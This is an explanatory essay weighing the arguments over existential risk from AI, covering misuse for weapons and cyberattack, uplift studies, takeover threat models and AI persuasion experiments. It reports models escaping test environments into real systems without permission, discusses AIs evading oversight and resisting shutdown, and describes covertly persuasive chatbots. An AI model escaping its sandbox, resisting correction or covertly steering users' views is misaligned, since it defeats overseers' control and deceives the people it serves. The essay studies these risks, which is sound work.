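# Is advanced AI a source of existential catastrophe? The arguments for and against, and the charge of guesswork

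## What does it mean to call AI an existential risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control over the future from which humanity never recovers. For decades the idea was mostly confined to a few mathematicians and philosophers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, signed a public warning about it, and by the autumn of 2026 American politicians as far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders were voicing alarm. Among the idea's serious critics, some think the scenarios go far beyond what the technology can do, some think the probabilities people quote are guesses, and others think the subject distracts from damage AI is doing now.

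### Existential, catastrophic, present

An existential catastrophe is one that humanity can never recover from, because everyone dies, civilisation collapses for good, or people permanently lose the power to decide their own future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as millions of deaths, that humanity could still survive and recover from. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause or worsen, such as fraud, biased decisions, privacy loss and damage to users' mental health.

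*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) shows that people on both sides of the argument conflate these terms. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the most prominent people worried about its risks, seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. If AI turned out to help a terrorist make a virus that could kill a million people, a reader who treats the terms as synonyms would count this as evidence for extinction. But it would support only a catastrophic risk, and the step from a million deaths to eight billion would still need an argument. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a pandemic isn't worth preventing because it would leave survivors.

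Critics of the existential-risk argument also blur the term. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, treated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as one thing and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. This confuses how bad a harm is with how soon it comes, since someone might expect an AI takeover within three years. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on biased face recognition, moves in her book *Unmasking AI* between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them. If a faulty algorithm denies a patient treatment and the patient dies, that is a grave present harm, but it is almost no evidence for or against a risk of extinction.

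"Existential" has a narrow and a wide sense. The philosopher Toby Ord includes permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia, while Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use the word mainly for extinction, because most public discussion does. The wide sense is more useful here, since a takeover would first disempower people and might or might not then kill them. But the ambiguity means that probability estimates that look similar may describe different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and a collapse of civilisation or loss of control to others. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10 to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome".

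### Misuse and loss of control

AI could lead to catastrophe in two main ways. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm, most obviously by making biological or chemical weapons. In loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, and people can no longer stop them. Swoboda and colleagues make the same distinction, except that they group accidents with misuse.

Misuse requires less of the technology, because a human supplies the malice and the AI only has to supply knowledge or designs that the attacker could not easily get elsewhere. The AI needs no goals of its own and no general intelligence, and a specialised program for designing molecules might be enough. This route does assume that the help makes a practical difference to someone who must still find materials, equipment and a way to spread the weapon, and that safeguards fail. For the result to be existential,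 the weapon must also kill everyone or damage civilisation beyond repair, which is much harder than killing a large number of people.

Loss-of-control scenarios assume much more about the AI. They usually involve a system at least as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks, or a superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Roughly, the argument is that developers fail to specify what they want, and that a capable system pursuing something else has reason to resist correction. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not bring about a loss of control. But all of those abilities come in degrees, and events in the summer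 of 2026 showed some of them in partial form.

The two routes can overlap. A rogue system might use the same engineered virus that a terrorist would, or a person might set a dangerous system loose on purpose. Still, someone can consistently believe in one route and reject the other. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI poses many real risks but denies that machines are trying to take over the world or will be any time soon.

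### From Good to the one-sentence statement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. An AI system that could improve its own intelligence would get better at making further improvements, and by repeating this process it would far surpass humans in a fairly short time. People now call this process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

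Good's idea is about ability and leaves largely open what such a machine would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His answer centres on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. On this view, almost any ambitious goal would make a machine a threat to humanity, even if it felt no hatred. Both men wrote before there was anything like a present-day chatbot to examine, which people worried about AI see as foresight and sceptics see as a reason to suspect that the theory is not grounded in the technology.

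The audience changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did more than a hundred professors of AI and the heads of the main companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. The statement gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which is presumably why so many people could sign it. It also lists extinction alongside two dangers that most people would class as catastrophic.

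Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected to hearing such warnings from people who had invested billions in the companies concerned, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the erosion of privacy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. Later contributions have added little to this exchange, despite enormous changes in the technology.

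### The autumn of 2026

Resignations over safety were nothing new by 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reviews earlier ones. Jan Leike complained when he left OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and 6.1 million people saw his post. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million people.

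Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from test environments and entered real computer systems without permission, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. In August, OpenAI paused training its latest models for two weeks and then resumed under tighter controls, according to the AFP report in The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

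On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, not fake. Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and in his view private companies should not make that choice alone. Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. He also judged the risk from current models to be low, but this received less attention.

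More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post. Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the country has a federal regulator. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks this warning spread when others hadn't because a year of rising stakes had made people more ready to react. Lichtenberg points to public anger over data centres, and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim becomes more believable because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence for or against the warning.

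The episode is better evidence about what insiders believe. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, which counts against sceptics' long-held suspicion that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Marcus, a critic of the companies, accepts that at least some people there really hold these fears, but he sees less reason to think that their expertise extends to how the world works outside their technical field. That seems broadly right. Insiders do know things that outsiders don't, especially about unreleased models, but a model's test results cannot by themselves settle whether anyone could use it to exterminate a species.

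In November, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, spoke alongside Hinton at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Days later, on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement attacking Anthropic's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people have signed. Anthropic went public the next day and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Critics can take the sum as proof that talk of doom is good for business, while people worried about AI can take it as proof that nobody is slowing down.

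### Where people stand

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One technical podcast is a narrow sample, but the finding fits most of the debate, in which four broad positions stand out.

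Some people think catastrophe is likely unless AI development changes course. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their view in the title of their bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Christiano takes a position close to this one in his lecture.

A larger group of signatories and researchers thinks the outcome is uncertain but the danger is serious enough to be a priority. Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei are in this group, and Hinton admits that his estimate is a gut feeling. Its members disagree about what to do. Anthropic has argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate.

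Others expect AI to transform society at a pace set by human institutions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor provided the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid progress and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but think the speed of human and organisational change matters more. They want much more work on resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm.

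The last group regards the scenarios as a fantasy that serves AI companies. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) describes an industry subculture that believes it is building a "machine god". It groups doomers with boosters because both take powerful AI to be inevitable. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that a warning of extinction is also a claim that the work deserves unprecedented investment.

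This last position combines two separate claims, since the scenarios might be real and still enrich the companies that describe them. Marcus holds nearly the reverse of the industry's view. He thinks the fear is sincere but the extinction story is wrong, and that a decade of telling it has made the companies richer. LeCun doesn't fit neatly into one camp either, since he thinks the risks are overstated but manageable with countermeasures. The camps also don't follow party lines. Two days before Seymour's article appeared in a socialist magazine, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told the left-wing readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

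## Could AI help people make weapons of mass destruction?

Very few people want to kill on a massive scale, very few have the skill to make a biological or chemical weapon that could do it, and hardly anyone has both the intent and the skill. The misuse argument is that AI could give the skill to people who already have the intent, so that more of them could make a serious attempt. AI might also help experts design weapons worse than any that exist now.

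The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group with both intent and skill. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, writes that the cult was founded in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific expertise. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. The cult's attacks killed dozens of people. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million. Nielsen fears that advanced AI will increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

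Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand people want to commit mass murder and one in a hundred of them has the skill to make a serious attempt. If AI raises that share to one in ten, the number who could try rises from ten to a hundred, though nobody has become more malicious. But if another obstacle, such as getting hold of materials, stops 999 out of every thousand skilled people, even those hundred would probably not produce a single weapon. The risk therefore depends a lot on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and on how much the other obstacles matter.

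### Chatbots and design tools

A general chatbot can explain a scientific paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed, even for someone who doesn't know the technical vocabulary. A biological design tool is a specialised program, trained on molecular data, that predicts or proposes structures such as proteins. Its output is of little use to someone who can't interpret it or make what it describes. The main risk from chatbots is therefore that more people could attempt an attack, while the main risk from design tools is that a skilled group could make a more harmful weapon. The distinction is becoming less clear because chatbots can now write code and run specialised programs for their users.

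In the best-known demonstration with a design tool, from 2022, Urbina and co-authors took an AI system built to find medicines and used it to find poisons. According to Swoboda and colleagues, it generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. The result was alarming because it took so little to repurpose the system.

However, the candidates' toxicity was only a computer's prediction. To turn one into a weapon, a chemist would have to work out how to make it, obtain the ingredients, check that it was stable and as poisonous as predicted, and find a way to expose people to it. The chemical agents that states developed in the twentieth century are also already lethal enough for any terrorist, so a shortage of poisonous molecules can't be why chemical massacres are rare.

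Swoboda and colleagues suggest that similar methods could produce pathogens that spread more easily or resist treatment. That would matter more than designing toxic molecules, because pathogens multiply. Pathogens are also harder to design, because a virus's spread depends on how it behaves in human bodies and populations, which is much harder to predict than whether a small molecule is toxic.

### Two measurements of uplift

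Two studies from February 2026 measured what novices could do with AI, and at first sight their results conflict.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people with little or no experience of complex biology on eight sets of hard questions and computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. Ten participants, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each under one of the two conditions. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

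Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues had expert results for four of the question sets, and on three of them the novices with AI beat the experts, who could use the internet but not AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

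Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a laboratory rather than on a screen. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus doesn't cause disease. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

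Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better at keeping human cells alive and growing, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval (the range that, under the model, has a 95% probability of containing the true figure) ran from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fourfold gain like the one in the on-screen tasks looks unlikely for this kind of work.

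The participants' chat records partly explain this result. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for some procedures, but frequently gave wrong answers on a task that required precise analysis of genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to notice such mistakes or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

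The trial is weaker evidence against uplift than its headline result suggests. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, by supplying an equipped laboratory and splitting the work into separate tasks. They made other things harder, since participants couldn't study at home, had only four hours of training in using AI, and had to stop after eight weeks.

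Both studies used models of the same generation, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so better models can't explain the difference in their results. Most likely, AI in mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with answering questions about biology but only a little with practical work. Developers have replaced those models several times since, and neither study shows how much a novice would gain from the newer ones.

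### What the developers report

For newer models, much of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports tests that included trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model, and sessions in which experts probed it for dangerous help. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give such help, and released it with stronger safeguards. Several other developers did the same that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts.

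A company's failure to rule out a danger doesn't show that the danger is real, and the early planning trials were tiny. Zhang and colleagues mention samples of eight to ten people. But Anthropic's later statements are firmer. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

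In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2. *CB Threat Models* lists the model's weaknesses, including a tendency to over-complicate plans and trouble telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. In June, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5 but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the later Claude Fable 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and released it with biological safeguards.

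These are a company's judgements of its own products, and commercial secrecy makes them hard for outsiders to check. The company may also be playing up the danger to impress people, though such an admission means more safeguards and more attention from regulators. The change in these judgements over time is more informative than any one of them. In little more than a year, Anthropic went from being unable to rule out that its models could give serious help with known weapons to treating that ability as established, and the debate shifted to new weapons.

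This is hard to reconcile with a laboratory trial in which AI barely helped. The difference may be entirely because the models are newer. But writing a plan for experts to grade is much more like answering the questions in Zhang and colleagues' study than doing the bench work in Boston, and someone might still fail to carry out a plan that experts rated highly.

### From knowing to doing

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still doubt the conclusion, because knowledge is only one of the obstacles. Someone who wants to build a weapon must get materials and equipment without attracting attention, do delicate work by hand, and find out whether the product works, which for a new weapon means testing it in secret. Better advice removes none of these problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers hold people back, so neither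 side can assume the answer.

Both sides can use Aum Shinrikyo as evidence. The cult had recruits with scientific training, weapons programmes and years to work, yet its attacks killed dozens of people rather than millions. To a sceptic, this means that mass killing is difficult even for a determined and well-equipped group. Nielsen concludes instead that the world was lucky the cult wasn't more competent, and that AI could supply what it lacked. Who is right depends on why the cult failed. A capable chatbot would have made it much more dangerous if it mostly lacked good advice, but would have helped less if the main obstacles were the difficulty of the physical work and the delays caused by secrecy.

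The Boston trial gives some support to the second reading, but only for beginners. A small group with a laboratory, money and some trained people has already overcome many of the obstacles that stopped the novices, so expert advice might be the main thing it lacks. Anthropic's June warning was about groups like this. They seem a more plausible danger than the lone amateur often described in public discussion, though there are far fewer of them.

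The physical obstacles may also shrink. Swoboda and colleagues point out that gene synthesis is getting cheaper and easier to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't cover AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. If machines did most of the handling, a novice would need less manual skill. Testing would remain a problem, at least until computer predictions became good enough to replace it.

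Another common objection is that this information was already public. Nielsen thinks this was reasonable for early chatbots but is getting weaker, because much of an outstanding scientist's work is combining scattered findings into something usable. The two uplift studies test the objection directly, because their control groups could use the internet but not AI. In the screen-based study, people with the internet alone did far worse than those who also had AI, so having access to information wasn't the same as being able to use it. In the laboratory study, however, people with the internet alone did nearly as well.

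Those results also lend some support to the complaint that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI, exaggerate its practical value. One leading model in 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, yet models of that generation made little difference to people doing laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evaluation gap". But benchmarks can also understate the danger. They usually test a model on single questions, whereas an attacker could spend weeks working with several models, and might learn to use them better than Zhang and colleagues' volunteers did.

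Society can also defend itself against such attacks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor for misuse, although anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. Governments can control laboratory equipment, suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and police and intelligence agencies can watch groups that talk about the apocalypse. AI can help with this work and speed up vaccine design. Nielsen calls the appeal to such institutions "the best skeptical response of all", and he accepts that societies have handled thousands of new technologies by fixing problems as they came up.

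Nielsen answers that this approach works only if dangerous abilities arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and they might not. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a former teacher of physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen is writing about superintelligence, and present systems fall short of that. With today's models there is still time to put defences in place, and the danger from future models depends partly on whether anyone does.

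### Cyberattack

Breaking into computer networks is a useful second case because most of the physical obstacles are absent, although it isn't mass destruction in the ordinary sense. An AI system can carry out the attack itself, without a laboratory or a person to do the physical work. AI has advanced much faster in hacking than in biology, as we would expect if the sceptics are right that physical work holds it back in biology.

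The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network the institute had built. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months on the network, followed many of the practices that defenders recommend, and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 runs, at a median cost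 of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra was slower but got through in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

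The test had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The lack of a security team may matter most, because a competent one may soon cut off an intruder who sets off alarms, whereas an intruder in a simulation can keep making mistakes for hours without being stopped.

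Other evidence suggests that models' cyber abilities are improving quickly but still have limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite". OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if the model can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI said its results supported the rating.

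Outside the laboratory, defenders moved first. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote in September that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech that by early November the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

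On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked increase since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used AI to go after familiar weaknesses more quickly, cheaply and persistently, often with inexpensive open models, and none of the attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. The attacks fall some way short of the feats in AISI's simulation, which suggests that AI's first effect on real attacks has been to increase familiar kinds rather than produce new ones.

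It is still disputed whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, called the outcome uncertain. By September David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thought that attackers had the advantage for now, because defenders could not yet use AI as freely. Slow patching also helps attackers. A software maker may fix a flaw in a day, but the fix protects nobody until the organisations that use the software install it. Many are slow to do so, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't.

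To kill large numbers of people, a cyberattack would have to disable something they depend on to stay alive, such as power, water or hospitals, and keep it disabled. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, but that forecast does not extend to mass deaths. Engineers can usually repair a power grid, even if it takes weeks, but nobody can switch off a pathogen that has begun to spread. That is why people who fear that misuse could end in extinction worry more about biology.

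## Could AI do mass harm by manipulating people?

AI might do mass harm by changing what people believe and do, but discussions of this often fail to separate four claims. The first is that AI can change someone's opinion in a conversation, and the second is that it can do so cheaply for millions of people. The third is that AI will harm individual users, for example by steering them into bad decisions about health or money. The fourth is that an AI system could gain power by recruiting people or turning them against one another. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it doesn't establish the other three, because someone persuaded by a chatbot can still vote as before, come to no harm and refuse to help it.

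### Changing minds in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could persuade British adults on 707 political issues, collecting nearly 77,000 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, those who talked to the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved by 11.8 points, and those who talked to Grok-3 by 9.1. These figures are points on the agreement scale, not the percentage of people who switched sides.

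In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are some evidence against the common fear that AI will find each person's psychological weak spot. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

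Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking showed that 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The falsehoods don't seem to add to the persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Presumably a model runs out of true claims to make when it has to keep producing more.

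Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The extra training developers give a finished model mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training were 3.5 points apart, and a small open model trained specifically to persuade matched the weaker of them. So controlling the largest systems won't be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

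People are harder to persuade when they are choosing a president. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump one moved potential Harris voters by 2.3. A similar experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts had a larger effect, of more than ten points, probably because fewer people had a settled opinion.

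AI is also better at this than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. Later, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. When they competed again, they trailed by 4.1 points.

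The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and human-length messages, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the volume of information rather than from special insight into human psychology. This ability is impressive, but it falls far short of being able to make anyone believe anything. More worryingly, participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

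The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

### From opinions to actions

An opinion does little harm unless someone acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, so up to one person in five signed who otherwise wouldn't have.

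The instructions that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but it got signatures mainly from existing supporters. Getting sympathisers to act is a different skill from converting opponents, and is probably more useful to anyone who wants recruits.

These actions took little effort or money, though. When participants could raise money for the campaign by clicking a screen up to a hundred times, AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect wasn't statistically significant when one popular petition was excluded. In the contest with human experts, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional fundraisers got an extra 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision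 to donate. Signing a petition or giving a few pence is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer, but it is a much smaller commitment than risking a job or breaking the law.

### Reaching millions

Most of this evidence comes from studies that paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 registered American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some voters had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest had an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the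 policy at the end.

The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by about one. The one-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive scale detected a small effect.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it connects with everyday conversations about work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, and 40% still never encountered it. Even people who did encounter it barely changed their views, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep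 using it.

This result is reassuring if the worry is that a company will slip political arguments into ordinary chats. A less subtle attempt would be easier to catch, as in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. But the result shouldn't reassure us about subjects that people raise themselves. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media, a similar hidden instruction had about five times the effect of the covert arguments on basic income, and more than half of it remained three weeks later. People consult chatbots about many things, but seldom about elections. In late September 2026, six weeks before the US midterms, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

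Suppose a million people vote in an election, and just before polling day 5% of them have a long conversation with a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them. If it wins over 20% of those people, it changes 10,000 votes, or 1% of the total. That could decide a close race, but it is far too few to turn a whole population against its institutions. An equally persuasive chatbot on the other side could cancel out the effect, unless one company controls both. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

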